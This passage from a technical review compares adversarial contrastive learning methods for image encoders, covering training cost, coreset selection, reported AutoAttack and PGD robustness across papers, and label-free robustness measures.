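|---|---|---|---|---|
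| SimCLR | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| AMOC | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| DeACL, second stage | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| RoCL | 7 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| ACL | 10 | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| AdvCL | 10 | 5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| BYORL | 80 | 2 | 82 | 41 |

BYORL is so expensive because it attacks each of its two views for 40 steps.

The count leaves out views that get only a forward pass, such as those in BYORL's target network or DeACL's teacher. It also tends to overstate the compute used by attacks, because it treats all passes as equal, while an attack step needs the gradient only for the pixels, not for the weights. On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues put ACL's compute at 4.4 times that of ordinary contrastive learning, whereas the count gives seven. On CIFAR-10, their supervised training used 120 epochs with ten attack steps, or 1,320 passes per image, while ACL's 1,000 epochs used 14,000. ACL therefore used 10.6 times as many passes,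 but its measured training time was 8.2 times as long.

### Adding the costs instead of multiplying them

DeACL is faster than methods that train one network, even though it trains two, one after the other. Zhang and colleagues explain why with round numbers. Compared with ordinary supervised training, learning without labels needs about ten times as many epochs, and attacks make each epoch about seven times slower. Doing both at once therefore takes 10 × 7 = 70 times as long as ordinary training, while doing them separately takes 10 + 7 = 17 times as long.

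This works only if the second stage needs no more epochs than supervised training, which is plausible because the teacher's vectors replace labels.

Counting passes also gives a four- or fivefold saving, in line with 70/17, which is about 4. DeACL's first stage is 1,000 epochs of SimCLR, or 2,000 passes per image, and a second stage of $E$ epochs adds $7E$. If $E$ is 200, the length of supervised adversarial training in Fan and colleagues' comparison, the total is 3,400 passes, about a quarter of ACL's 14,000. If $E$ is 100, the total is 2,700, about a fifth.

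In both cases the first stage, which involves no attacks, accounts for more than half of the passes. Shortening the teacher's training would save the most, and in ProFeAT's tests most of the benefit of training the teacher longer came by epoch 500. Starting from an encoder that someone else has trained removes the first stage.

### Measured times

Four groups have published training times for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Fan and colleagues used four TITAN Xp GPUs, Luo and colleagues used one RTX 3090, and Xu and colleagues used one RTX A5000. Zhang and colleagues report GPU-days, the number of days a run took multiplied by the number of GPUs.

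| Method | TITAN Xp (hours) | GPU-days | RTX 3090 (hours) | RTX A5000 (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 3.9 | – | – | 5.2 |
| RoCL | 34.2 | 3.18 | – | – |
| ACL | 35.2 | 2.65 | 32.7 | 42.8 |
| AdvCL | 105.0 | 12.60 | 105.0 | 57.8 |
| DynACL | – | – | 29.4 | 42.9 |
| DynACL++ | – | – | 30.3 | – |
| DeACL | – | 0.45 | – | – |

Converting the GPU-days to hours and merging the columns gives misleading results. ACL's 2.65 GPU-days are 64 hours on one card, about twice as long as the same method took on the RTX 3090. DeACL's 0.45 days are 10.8 hours, which would make it 2.7 times as fast as DynACL. Comparing each method with ACL in its own column instead makes DeACL 5.3 times as fast as DynACL. The second estimate is better because it cancels out differences in hardware, but it still assumes that the ratio between two methods is the same in every setup.

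The pass count underestimates AdvCL's computing time relative to ACL's. It gives a ratio of 1.1, but the reported ratio is 3.0 in the first column, 4.8 in the second, 3.2 in the third and 1.4 in the fourth. Some of the variation may come from the number of cards. Zhang and colleagues ran AdvCL on four cards and ACL on one, and dividing work among cards usually wastes some time, which GPU-days count on every card. The code may also recompute the other views' representations at every step of an attack on one view, though they need computing only once, and this would take far more work than the pass count includes. Luo and colleagues may have taken the third column's 105.0 hours for AdvCL from Fan and colleagues' paper, since the two figures match to the decimal despite quite different hardware.

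The AdvCL times don't include training the ImageNet encoder that supplies its clusters, which can be downloaded already trained. A SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10 worked about as well in Fan and colleagues' ablation, but training it would add 2,000 passes per image to AdvCL's 15,000.

It is less clear whether DeACL's 0.45 days include its first stage. Zhang and colleagues plot the figure as "total training time," which suggests that they do. At ACL's measured speed, 0.45 days are enough for about 2,400 passes per image, which covers the first stage and about 50 epochs of the second. But if SimCLR takes a bit less than a quarter as long as ACL, as it does on ImageNet, the first stage alone would take 0.6 days, so it must have run on faster code or been left out. Even with another 0.4 to 0.6 days added for the first stage, DeACL would still be two and a half to three times as fast as ACL.

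Luo and colleagues attribute DynACL's small speed advantage over ACL on the RTX 3090 to the stop-gradient, which removes part of the backward computation. The A5000 times support this explanation, because Xu and colleagues left out the stop-gradient and the momentum encoder, and their DynACL took as long as ACL. The changing augmentation and loss weights therefore add almost no training time.

### Attacks with a single step

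Attacks take up most of the passes, so the obvious way to reduce computation is to use fewer attack steps. In supervised training, a single large step can be enough. Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 that way in 25 minutes and got 41.04% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

The same shortcut failed without labels. Using one attack step of size 10/255 reduced ACL's passes from 14 to six and its training time from 42.8 hours to 21.7. But with a linear classifier trained on clean images (SLF), the encoder had 86.70% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Training the classifier on attacked images (ALF) raised accuracy under AutoAttack only to 0.11%. DynACL did little better, with 1.02% under AutoAttack using SLF and 3.27% using ALF.

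BYORL failed in much the same way when its training attack was too short. But Xu and colleagues present their test as a first attempt and tried only one step size, so a more careful one-step method might still work.

### Choosing which images to train on

Robustness-aware coreset selection (RCS) keeps the five-step attack but reduces the number of images. After a warm-up on the whole training set, the network trains on a small subset, called a *coreset*, and RCS chooses a new one every 20 epochs.

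An earlier method of this kind for supervised adversarial training needed labels. RCS instead judges images by a measure of robustness that needs none, the *representational divergence*:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{RD}}(x; \theta) = d\big(g(f_\theta(\tilde{x})),\, g(f_\theta(x))\big), \qquad \tilde{x} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} d\big(g(f_\theta(x')),\, g(f_\theta(x))\big)$$

This is the furthest that an attack within the budget can move the projection head's output for an image. The distance $d$ is the KL divergence by default, but two other distances gave nearly the same results. The ideal coreset $S$ is the one that leaves the network with the lowest total divergence on a separate set of unlabeled images, $U$:

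$$S^* = \arg\min_{S \subseteq X,\; |S| \leq k|X|} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RD}}\Big(U;\; \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACL}}(S; \theta)\Big)$$

Here $X$ is the training set and $k$ is the share of it to keep. Solving this exactly would mean training a network to completion on every possible subset. RCS replaces the full training with single gradient steps and builds the coreset greedily, one batch at a time:

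1. Divide the training images into batches, and compute the gradient $q_m$ of the ACL loss for each batch $m$.
2. Compute the gradient $q_U$ of the divergence on $U$.
3. Add the batch with the largest dot product $q_U \cdot q_m$ to the coreset.
4. Update a copy of the network with that batch's gradient, and go back to step 2 until the coreset is full.

The dot product is a sensible score because a training step of size $\eta$ on batch $m$ lowers the divergence by about $\eta\, q_U \cdot q_m$. Suppose a network has two weights and $q_U$ is (1, 0). A batch with gradient (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.8, while one with gradient (0.5, 2.0) scores only 0.5. The second batch would change the network more, but mostly in a direction that doesn't affect the divergence.

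CIFAR-10 has about 98 batches of 512 images, and a 20% coreset holds 19 of them. The greedy search computes 98 batch gradients and 19 gradients on $U$ instead of comparing all of the roughly $10^{20}$ ways to choose 19 batches from 98. To save more time, RCS uses only the projection head's gradients and runs three attack steps instead of five during selection.

Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the greedy choice can fall short of the best one. They add a constant reward for each selected image, which doesn't change which subset of a given size is best but gives the objective roughly diminishing returns, and greedy search has known guarantees for objectives with that property. The bound is very loose, so the case for RCS depends on the experiments. For a coreset of 10,000 images, the bound allows the total divergence on $U$ to exceed the best possible value by thousands, although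 $U$ is much smaller than the training set.

### Time saved and accuracy lost

With ACL on CIFAR-10, a warm-up of 100 epochs and SLF, Xu and colleagues measured the following:

| Images used after the warm-up | Hours | AutoAttack (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42.8 | 39.19 | 78.87 |
| 20%, random | 11.8 | 29.87 | 72.01 |
| 20%, RCS | 13.0 | 37.21 | 75.96 |
| 10%, random | 8.3 | 27.19 | 70.68 |
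| 10%, RCS | 9.3 | 34.30 | 74.67 |
| 5%, random | 6.5 | 22.96 | 67.45 |
| 5%, RCS | 7.6 | 32.49 | 72.56 |

As expected, a run with a 20% coreset takes as long as 100 + 0.2 × 900 = 280 full epochs, or 12.0 hours. Choosing the images adds about another hour.

A 20% coreset makes ACL 3.3 times as fast but lowers its robustness by two points and its clean accuracy by three. DynACL loses even less, with AutoAttack accuracy falling from 45.05% to 44.32% and clean accuracy by 0.2 points, while its training time drops from 42.9 hours to 13.1. The paper's claim that RCS does not significantly hurt robustness is fair for that case but generous for others. Robustness falls by almost seven points for ACL with a 5% coreset, by 3.5 for AdvCL with a 10% coreset, and by 3.2 for DynACL on STL-10 even with a 20% coreset.

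Two settings offer a way to buy accuracy back. With a 20% coreset and a warm-up of 300 epochs, ACL reached 39.01% under AutoAttack in 19.6 hours, so it matched the full run in less than half the time. Choosing a new coreset every 10 epochs instead of every 20 raised robust accuracy to 38.17% and took 15.6 hours, while choosing every 50 epochs lowered it to 35.54% and took 12.2. (The text of the paper describes this the wrong way round, with longer intervals as slower and more accurate.)

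RCS's lead over random selection is surprisingly large, because RCS picks whole batches of 512 arbitrary images, which should be much alike on average. Picking batches of 64 allowed a far finer choice but added only 0.3 points. Xu and colleagues found that the chosen images resemble the full training set more closely than a random subset does and that the ten classes are almost equally represented, which may partly explain the lead.

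Xu and colleagues don't report a shorter run on all the images, which would be a more useful baseline than random selection. In the AMOC experiments, which give a rough idea of how it would do, cutting ACL from 1,000 epochs to 200 lowered PGD accuracy under SLF by 7.5 points. A 200-epoch run would take about 8.6 hours on the A5000, while RCS with 10% of the images takes 9.3 hours and loses 4.9 points under AutoAttack. The attacks and training code differ, but RCS looks like the better use of the time.

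### ImageNet-1K

ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet, has 1.28 million training images, about 26 times as many as CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues estimated that 200 epochs of ACL on the full set would take 650.2 hours, or 27 days, on four A5000 GPUs. They instead used RCS with a 5% coreset, which took 111.8 hours.

They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and trained a wide 28-layer ResNet. The gradients of about 2,500 batches did not fit in GPU memory, so RCS chose images separately within groups of 100 batches. The paper gives the warm-up as 200 epochs, which would be the entire run. This must be a mistake for 20, because 20 full epochs and 180 epochs on 5% of the images take as long as 29 full epochs. Training on all the images for 200 epochs took 650.2 hours, and 29/200 of that is 94.3 hours, the time they list for random selection.

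They then trained classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 on the resulting encoders. Each cell gives AutoAttack accuracy and then clean accuracy, in percent:

| Test dataset and pretraining | Hours | SLF | ALF | AFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attacks, all images | 147.4 | 0.01 / 84.36 | 10.00 / 10.00 | 49.71 / 86.63 |
| CIFAR-10, ACL, random 5% | 94.3 | 15.89 / 68.75 | 27.14 / 59.57 | 50.12 / 84.75 |
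| CIFAR-10, ACL, RCS 5% | 111.8 | 22.45 / 70.02 | 31.13 / 63.94 | 52.21 / 85.23 |
| CIFAR-100, no attacks, all images | 147.4 | 0.01 / 57.34 | 0.06 / 9.32 | 25.11 / 61.33 |
| CIFAR-100, ACL, random 5% | 94.3 | 10.50 / 38.53 | 11.93 / 28.44 | 25.46 / 59.63 |
| CIFAR-100, ACL, RCS 5% | 111.8 | 14.55 / 40.28 | 14.89 / 33.15 | 28.24 / 60.25 |

After adversarial full fine-tuning (AFF), ACL with RCS was 2.5 to 3.1 points more robust than ordinary contrastive pretraining and about a point less accurate on clean images, and it took less time. It was weak as a frozen encoder, scoring 22.45% on CIFAR-10. That is ten points below a much smaller ResNet-18 trained for 7.6 hours on one GPU with a 5% coreset of CIFAR-10 itself.

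ICLR Blogposts presents this run as the first proof that adversarial contrastive learning is possible on large datasets. BYORL had already produced robust encoders from ImageNet without labels in 2021, so what is new is the use of ACL's loss and four ordinary GPUs. Training with labels is still faster where they exist. Xu and colleagues used labels to train the same network adversarially on a 5% coreset of ImageNet in 68.6 hours, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ALF was 79.72%, compared with 63.94% for the run without labels.

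The small images reduce training computation as much as the coreset does. An image at the more usual size of 224 by 224 has 49 times as many pixels, and the computation in a convolutional network grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels.

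## Reported robust accuracy and how far the figures can be compared

Three papers supply most of the AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18, and none of them covers every method. Fan and colleagues tested RoCL, ACL and AdvCL. Zhang and colleagues added their own method, DeACL, to that comparison. Luo and colleagues retested those first three methods and added DynACL and DynACL++. The papers agree on which methods are weak, but their figures for the same method can differ by several points, more than the gap between the best methods.

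### Frozen encoders

The table covers encoders with a linear classifier trained on clean images (SLF), under attacks of 8/255. Each cell gives AutoAttack accuracy and then clean accuracy, in percent.

| Pretraining | Source | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | Fan and colleagues | 42.22 / 79.77 | 19.53 / 50.53 | – |
| Supervised adversarial training | Luo and colleagues | 46.23 / 84.35 | 23.27 / 58.98 | 29.21 / 49.38 |
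| RoCL | Fan and colleagues | 28.38 / 79.90 | 8.66 / 49.53 | – |
| RoCL | Zhang and colleagues | 23.38 / 79.90 | 8.66 / 49.53 | – |
| RoCL | Luo and colleagues | 26.12 / 77.90 | 8.72 / 42.93 | 26.51 / 78.19 |
| ACL | Fan and colleagues | 39.13 / 77.88 | 16.33 / 47.51 | – |
| ACL | Luo and colleagues | 37.62 / 79.32 | 15.68 / 45.34 | 33.24 / 71.21 |
| AdvCL, with ImageNet clusters | Fan and colleagues | 42.57 / 80.85 | 19.78 / 48.34 | – |
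| AdvCL, without ImageNet | Luo and colleagues | 37.46 / 73.23 | 15.45 / 37.58 | 45.26 / 72.11 |
| DeACL | Zhang and colleagues | 45.31 / 80.17 | 20.34 / 52.79 | – |
| DynACL | Luo and colleagues | 45.04 / 77.41 | 19.25 / 45.73 | 46.59 / 69.67 |
| DynACL++ | Luo and colleagues | 46.46 / 79.81 | 20.05 / 52.26 | 47.21 / 70.93 |

RoCL is the least robust method on every dataset, and ACL is clearly more robust. DeACL, DynACL and DynACL++ have the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their results are within 1.4 points of each other.

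That gap is too small to rank the methods. Chance moves a score of this size by about half a point when the test uses all 10,000 images. DeACL's CIFAR-10 score probably comes from only 1,024 images, which would give it a 95% margin of about three points either way. When Addepalli and colleagues reran DeACL, they got 48.15%, which would put it first. Repeating a whole experiment adds more variation. Two 2023 papers by Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested plain ACL on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack accuracies of 37.39% and 39.19%.

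The three methods differ more in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, where DeACL and DynACL++ are both more than six points ahead of DynACL. Both also have slightly higher robust accuracy than DynACL.

Small gaps are also hard to interpret on the RobustSSL Benchmark, a public leaderboard for these methods. According to ICLR Blogposts, the benchmark ranks AIR first, but AIR added only 0.12 points to DynACL's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10.

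### RoCL's three scores

RoCL's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 28.38%, 23.38% or 26.12%, depending on the paper. The lowest figure, from Zhang and colleagues, is almost certainly a copying error. Of the 54 SLF and full fine-tuning figures they list for earlier methods, 52 match those of Fan and colleagues to the hundredth of a point. New experiments would not match so closely, so Zhang and colleagues must have copied the figures. The other two are both for RoCL, and each differs by one digit: 23.38 instead of 28.38 for CIFAR-10, and 22.28 instead of 22.38 for CIFAR-100 after full fine-tuning.

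The error may have spread, because Addepalli and colleagues took their ResNet-18 figures for existing methods from the DeACL paper.

The other two scores, 28.38% and 26.12%, seem to come from separate experiments. Both groups trained the linear classifier for 25 epochs. As with AdvCL, however, they used different learning rates on CIFAR-10, and Fan and colleagues report their best model while Luo and colleagues report the last result. Picking the best of several results tends to raise a score, so a two-point difference is unsurprising.

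RoCL's clean accuracy varies more. Kim and colleagues, who developed the method, trained their linear classifier for 150 epochs and got 83.71% on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.90% and 77.90% in the later papers. On CIFAR-100, the three figures are 56.13%, 49.53% and 42.93%. A classifier trained for only 25 epochs may not have converged, in which case the later figures understate how much class information RoCL's encoder contains. Shorter training would not explain the 6.6-point gap between the two later papers on CIFAR-100, where both used 25 epochs and the same starting learning rate.

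### ACL's outlying score

For ACL, the original paper is the one that disagrees with the rest. Jiang and colleagues reported a PGD accuracy of 30.31% under SLF, and Fan and colleagues measured 42.87%. Two other groups, including Xu, Li and Yang in their AMOC paper, also got more than 40%. The table adds the results with a linear classifier trained on attacked images (ALF):

| Source | SLF, PGD (%) | SLF, clean (%) | ALF, PGD (%) | ALF, clean (%) |
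|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 30.31 | 79.76 | 44.22 | 74.22 |
| Fan and colleagues | 42.87 | 77.88 | 45.40 | 77.71 |
| Luo and colleagues | 40.44 | 79.32 | – | 76.57 |
| Xu, Li and Yang | 40.67 | 82.08 | 44.99 | 74.18 |

The ALF results agree to within 1.2 points, so the encoders are probably about equally robust. If so, the disagreement must come from the linear classifier trained on clean images or from how the result was recorded. Running the encoder with the wrong normalization set would have given a PGD accuracy near zero, so that is not the cause.

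The 30.31% may be low because Jiang and colleagues' classifier relied more heavily on fragile features. If so, those features helped it little, because Xu, Li and Yang's classifier was more accurate on clean images and ten points more robust. The 30.31% could also be a misprint for 40.31%, which would fit the other results. Jiang and colleagues discuss the 44.22% in their text but never mention the 30.31%, so their text can't be used to check it. Whatever the cause, a figure of about 40% to 43% is better supported.

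In the original papers, RoCL is about ten points ahead of ACL under PGD (40.27% against 30.31%). But Fan et al. and Luo et al. tested both methods with AutoAttack and found ACL about 11 points ahead.

### Why RoCL's 40% shrinks under AutoAttack

PGD left RoCL with 39.54% accuracy in Fan and colleagues' tests, and AutoAttack left it with 28.38%. On CIFAR-100 its accuracy fell by more than half, from 18.79% to 8.66%. Most other methods lose much less. The table shows how many points each loses on CIFAR-10 when AutoAttack replaces 20-step PGD, both with a frozen encoder and after adversarial full fine-tuning (AFF):

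| Pretraining | Loss under SLF (points) | Loss after AFF (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised (Fan and colleagues' run) | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| RoCL | 11.2 | 3.5 |
| ACL | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| AdvCL | 7.9 | 3.0 |
| DeACL | 8.6 | 3.8 |
| DynACL | 3.4 | – |
| DynACL++ | 2.8 | – |

Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 barely lowered RoCL's accuracy, so too few steps can't explain its drop under AutoAttack. More steps don't help if the attack follows a poor direction. The published RoCL results give only AutoAttack's combined score, so they don't show which of its four attacks causes the drop.

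The last column shows that after AFF, every method, including RoCL, loses between three and four points. PGD's weakness against RoCL therefore comes from the frozen encoder or its linear classifier, and adversarial training with labels removes it.

Normalization may be one cause of the drop in accuracy from PGD to AutoAttack. RoCL processes clean and attacked images with the same batch normalization layers, and in supervised training such shared layers produced a network that looked robust under PGD but collapsed under AutoAttack. Shared layers can't be the full explanation, though, because AdvCL uses separate ones and still loses almost eight points.

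The attacks used in training may matter too. RoCL, AdvCL and DeACL, which have the largest losses, all attack one view of an image and pull it toward clean representations. ACL and DynACL attack both views together and have small losses. An encoder could learn to make the simpler attack fail without becoming as stable as that failure suggests. Separating these explanations would require training RoCL with separate normalization layers, or with both views attacked, and testing it with AutoAttack.

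RoCL's claim to rival supervised training depends on testing with PGD attacks. In Kim and colleagues' PGD tests, RoCL with adversarial linear finetuning (ALF) almost matched TRADES, a supervised method. Luo and colleagues also used ALF but tested with AutoAttack, and measured robust accuracy of 29.69% for RoCL and 47.00% for supervised adversarial training.

### After full fine-tuning

AFF brings the methods much closer together. Each cell again gives AutoAttack accuracy and then clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent:

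| Pretraining | Fan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.19 / 79.86 | – | 48.96 / 80.23 |
| RoCL | 47.88 / 81.01 | – | 45.02 / 78.51 |
| ACL | 49.27 / 82.19 | – | 49.46 / 82.11 |
| AdvCL, with ImageNet clusters | 49.77 / 83.62 | – | 49.97 / 83.27 |
| AdvCL, without ImageNet | – | – | 48.58 / 82.31 |
| DeACL | – | 50.39 / 83.95 | – |
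| DynACL | – | – | 50.54 / 81.84 |
| DynACL++ | – | – | 50.31 / 81.94 |

After AFF, all the scores lie between about 45% and 50.5%, whereas the frozen encoders ranged from 26% to 46%. Fine-tuning with labels and attacks hides most of the differences between encoders. The effect is even clearer for the older puzzle-based pretraining of Chen, Liu and colleagues. Fan and colleagues measured 16.07% for it under SLF but 48.13% after AFF, less than two points behind AdvCL.

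DeACL and AdvCL have slightly higher clean accuracy than the other methods, at 83% to 84%. ACL's robust accuracy is almost the same in both papers that tested it, so its benefit after adversarial full finetuning (AFF) is well established. RoCL's benefit is not well established, because it beats the supervised starting point by 1.7 points in one paper and trails it by 3.9 in the other.

The fine-tuning procedures also differ a little. All the methods use the TRADES loss for 25 epochs, but Luo and colleagues passed the clean images through the clean normalization set while generating attacks for their own two methods. They did not report how much this affects the results. DynACL leads DeACL by only 0.15 points, so even a tiny effect could reverse their order. DeACL's 50.39% equals 516 out of 1,024, which suggests another test on a small sample.

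On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy after AFF is 21.61% for supervised pretraining, 22.38% for RoCL, 23.63% for ACL, 24.72% for AdvCL and 25.48% for DeACL. DeACL's lead in clean accuracy is larger on this dataset, where it reached 59.86%, about three points more than AdvCL.

### Does pretraining without labels beat supervised training?

Two papers report that adversarial contrastive pretraining gives higher robust accuracy than supervised training, but they use different supervised baselines, and both leads are too small to mean much. Fan and colleagues' baseline has an AutoAttack accuracy of 42.22% on CIFAR-10, and AdvCL beats it by a third of a point. Luo and colleagues' baseline has 46.23%, and DynACL++ beats it by 0.23 points, or 23 of the 10,000 test images.

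Luo and colleagues' supervised baseline is four points more robust than Fan and colleagues' and 4.6 points more accurate on clean images, so the gap can't be explained by a tradeoff between robustness and clean accuracy. Luo and colleagues took their settings from a study that had carefully tuned supervised adversarial training. AdvCL is 3.7 points behind Luo's baseline.

TRADES scores slightly higher still. Under the same protocol, Addepalli and colleagues measured 47.60% for it with a ResNet-18, which is above the published scores of DynACL++ and DeACL but half a percentage point below what they measured when they reran DeACL.

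Even where robustness is equal, the networks trained with labels are more accurate on clean images. DynACL++ reaches 79.81%, while Luo and colleagues' supervised network reaches 84.35%. With ALF, DynACL++ leads by almost a point under AutoAttack (47.95% against 47.00%) but trails by 4.4 points on clean images.

The result is clearer on CIFAR-100, where the supervised network was more accurate than DeACL both under AutoAttack (23.27% against 20.34%) and on clean images (58.98% against 52.79%). The best evidence for pretraining without labels comes from larger networks. With a wide 34-layer ResNet, ProFeAT slightly outperformed TRADES on both CIFAR datasets.

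These comparisons all use ordinary baselines. The best supervised results are much higher, and by 2024 the top networks on the RobustBench leaderboard had passed 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Those networks were far larger than a ResNet-18 and trained on millions of additional generated images, so their results show how much robust accuracy can still improve but don't isolate the effect of labels.

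On STL-10, DynACL++ has an AutoAttack accuracy of 47.21%, compared with 29.21% for the supervised network. But supervised training can use only the 5,000 labeled images, while the other methods can also learn from 100,000 unlabeled ones. The supervised network's clean accuracy of 49.38% suggests that it had too little data to learn the classes well.

Fan and colleagues' transfer experiments help separate the effect of the pretraining method from that of additional images. They pretrained every encoder on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and then trained a linear classifier on STL-10. AdvCL reached 25.74% under AutoAttack and the supervised encoder 22.26%, a lead of 3.5 points. In Luo and colleagues' comparison on STL-10 itself, AdvCL led by 16 points. The settings differ in other ways, but most of the larger lead probably comes from the additional images.

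The STL-10 result is still useful to anyone with many pictures and few labels, but it doesn't show that contrastive learning works better than learning from labels. A stronger baseline would use the 5,000 labels to assign pseudo-labels to the other 100,000 images, then train adversarially on all the images. Luo and colleagues compared their method with a baseline of this kind, UAT++, on CIFAR-10 but not on STL-10.

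### Tiny-ImageNet and other parts of ImageNet

The main experiments in the papers that introduced RoCL, ACL, DeACL and DynACL use only CIFAR and STL-10 images. Fan and colleagues did test AdvCL and ACL on Tiny-ImageNet, a selection of 200 ImageNet classes usually distributed as 64-by-64-pixel images. They don't give the image size they used. Their standard test is 20-step PGD at 8/255, and they report no AutoAttack results for this dataset. They also tested SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The last column below is for encoders pretrained on Tiny-ImageNet, with a linear classifier trained on STL-10. Each cell gives PGD accuracy and then clean accuracy under SLF, in percent:

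| Pretraining | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet to STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 41.03 / 91.13 | 16.03 / 42.73 | 24.31 / 60.93 |
| ACL | 39.34 / 89.64 | 17.25 / 41.33 | 28.52 / 59.64 |
| AdvCL | 45.15 / 92.85 | 19.39 / 42.50 | 32.95 / 62.08 |

AdvCL has the highest accuracy under PGD on every dataset, but PGD overstates its robustness more than that of the other methods. On CIFAR-100, AdvCL's accuracy under AutoAttack was 71% of its accuracy under PGD, compared with 78% for ACL and 83% for the supervised network. If the same ratios held on Tiny-ImageNet, all three methods would have between 13% and 14% accuracy under AutoAttack, and AdvCL's lead would almost disappear.

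Pretraining on Tiny-ImageNet was also less useful for STL-10 than pretraining on CIFAR-10. AdvCL's PGD accuracy on STL-10 was 35.80% with a CIFAR-10 encoder and 32.95% with a Tiny-ImageNet encoder. The supervised encoder's accuracy fell more, from 30.45% to 24.31%. CIFAR-10 probably transfers better because it shares nine of its ten classes with STL-10, which makes it an easy test of transfer.

Later papers cover other parts of ImageNet, but their results can't be ranked against each other. On 100 classes, ACL had an AutoAttack accuracy of 9.24% after AFF in the ASTrA paper. DynACL had 57.15% on the ten easy classes of Imagenette, at 256 by 256 pixels. BYORL reached 45.44% on all 1,000 classes, but with a much larger network and an attack budget of 4/255, half the usual size. The ACL run on ImageNet-1K used 32-pixel images, and its published robustness scores are for CIFAR.

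### Measuring robustness without labels

Every score so far depends on a classifier, and therefore on labels and on how the classifier was trained. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) proposed measures that use only the encoder and a set of unlabeled images. The basic attack is PGD with the classification loss replaced by a distance $d$ between representations. It can move an image's representation away from the clean one or toward that of another image.

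The *breakaway risk* is the probability that an attacked image ends up closer to some other image than to its own clean version:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x, x'}\Big[d\big(f(\hat{x}), f(x')\big) < d\big(f(\hat{x}), f(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two random images, and $\hat{x}$ is the attacked version of $x$ whose representation has moved furthest. Small values can be misleading, because a risk of 0.25% in a collection of 100,000 images means that about 250 others are, on average, closer to the attacked image than its original is. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore also report *nearest-neighbor accuracy*, the share of attacked images whose closest clean image is still their own original.

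For the *overlap risk*, the attacker pulls two images toward each other. Write $\hat{x}^{\to x'}$ for $x$ pulled toward $x'$, and $\hat{x}'^{\to x}$ for the reverse. The *adversarial margin* is

$$\frac{d\big(f(x), f(\hat{x}'^{\to x})\big) - d\big(f(x), f(\hat{x}^{\to x'})\big)}{d\big(f(x), f(x')\big)}$$

and the overlap risk is the probability that it is negative. Suppose a truck and a frog are at distance 1. If the attacked frog stops 0.8 away from the clean truck and the attacked truck moves only 0.1 from its starting point, the margin is 0.7. If the frog gets within 0.3 and the truck moves 0.5, the margin is −0.2. The attacked frog is then closer to the clean truck than the attacked truck is.

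Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested six ordinary self-supervised encoders based on ResNet-50, and none was clearly the most robust. SimCLR had the lowest breakaway risk (0.039%). AMDIM, an earlier contrastive method, had the highest (0.414%) but also the lowest overlap risk (34.30%). Petrov and Kwiatkowska also compared how far an attack moved an image's representation with the distances between random pairs of images. After five steps at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), the typical shift exceeded the distance for 14% of random pairs with the PixPro encoder and 81% with AMDIM. After 50 steps, it exceeded the distance for 99.9% of pairs with every encoder, so the apparent difference in robustness came from stopping the attack early.

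They then fine-tuned a MoCo v2 encoder on attacked images in three ways. The first attack pulled images toward other images, the second pushed them away from their clean versions, and the third raised MoCo's contrastive loss, much as the attacks in RoCL and ACL do. The last two rows of the table give results from an impersonation test, in which an attacker changes a picture of a cat to give it the representation of a dog, or the reverse. The attacker knows the encoder but not the linear classifier built on it.

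| Measure (%) | Ordinary MoCo v2 | Toward another image | Away from the clean image | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy on ImageNet | 67 | 60 | 60 | 57 |
| Breakaway risk | 0.254 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Nearest-neighbor accuracy | 0.00 | 17.00 | 35.60 | 64.40 |
| Overlap risk | 91.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Median adversarial margin | −16.50 | 61.54 | 67.50 | 76.00 |
| Successful impersonations, 3 steps | 34.20 | 18.91 | 15.67 | 15.20 |
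| Successful impersonations, 50 steps | 76.43 | 76.22 | 71.79 | 71.89 |

The contrastive attack gives the best result on all four label-free measures and the lowest clean accuracy, which supports the choice of attack in RoCL and ACL. But the measures are poor predictors of a classifier's robustness. Fine-tuning cuts the overlap risk from 92% to zero, yet more than 70% of impersonation attempts still succeed with a 50-step attack. Petrov and Kwiatkowska mention a twofold drop in successful impersonations in their summary, but this is true only of the shortest attack. They add that the long attacks on the fine-tuned encoders leave distortions a person could notice.

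Label-free measures test whether images keep their identities, but users usually care about classes. Fan and colleagues described this mismatch for AdvCL.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska did not score RoCL, ACL or AdvCL, because differences in base models, datasets and training objectives would have made the comparison unfair. Their measures therefore can't settle the disagreements between the other papers.

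In a test of DeACL by another group, robustness to attacks on the representation did not carry over to attacks on the classifier. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, published in July 2024, used DeACL's second stage to fine-tune DINO, a large transformer pretrained without labels. With a linear classifier for CIFAR-10, the model had 91% clean accuracy, 73% under EmbedAttack, which targets the representation, and 2% under PGD aimed at the classifier.

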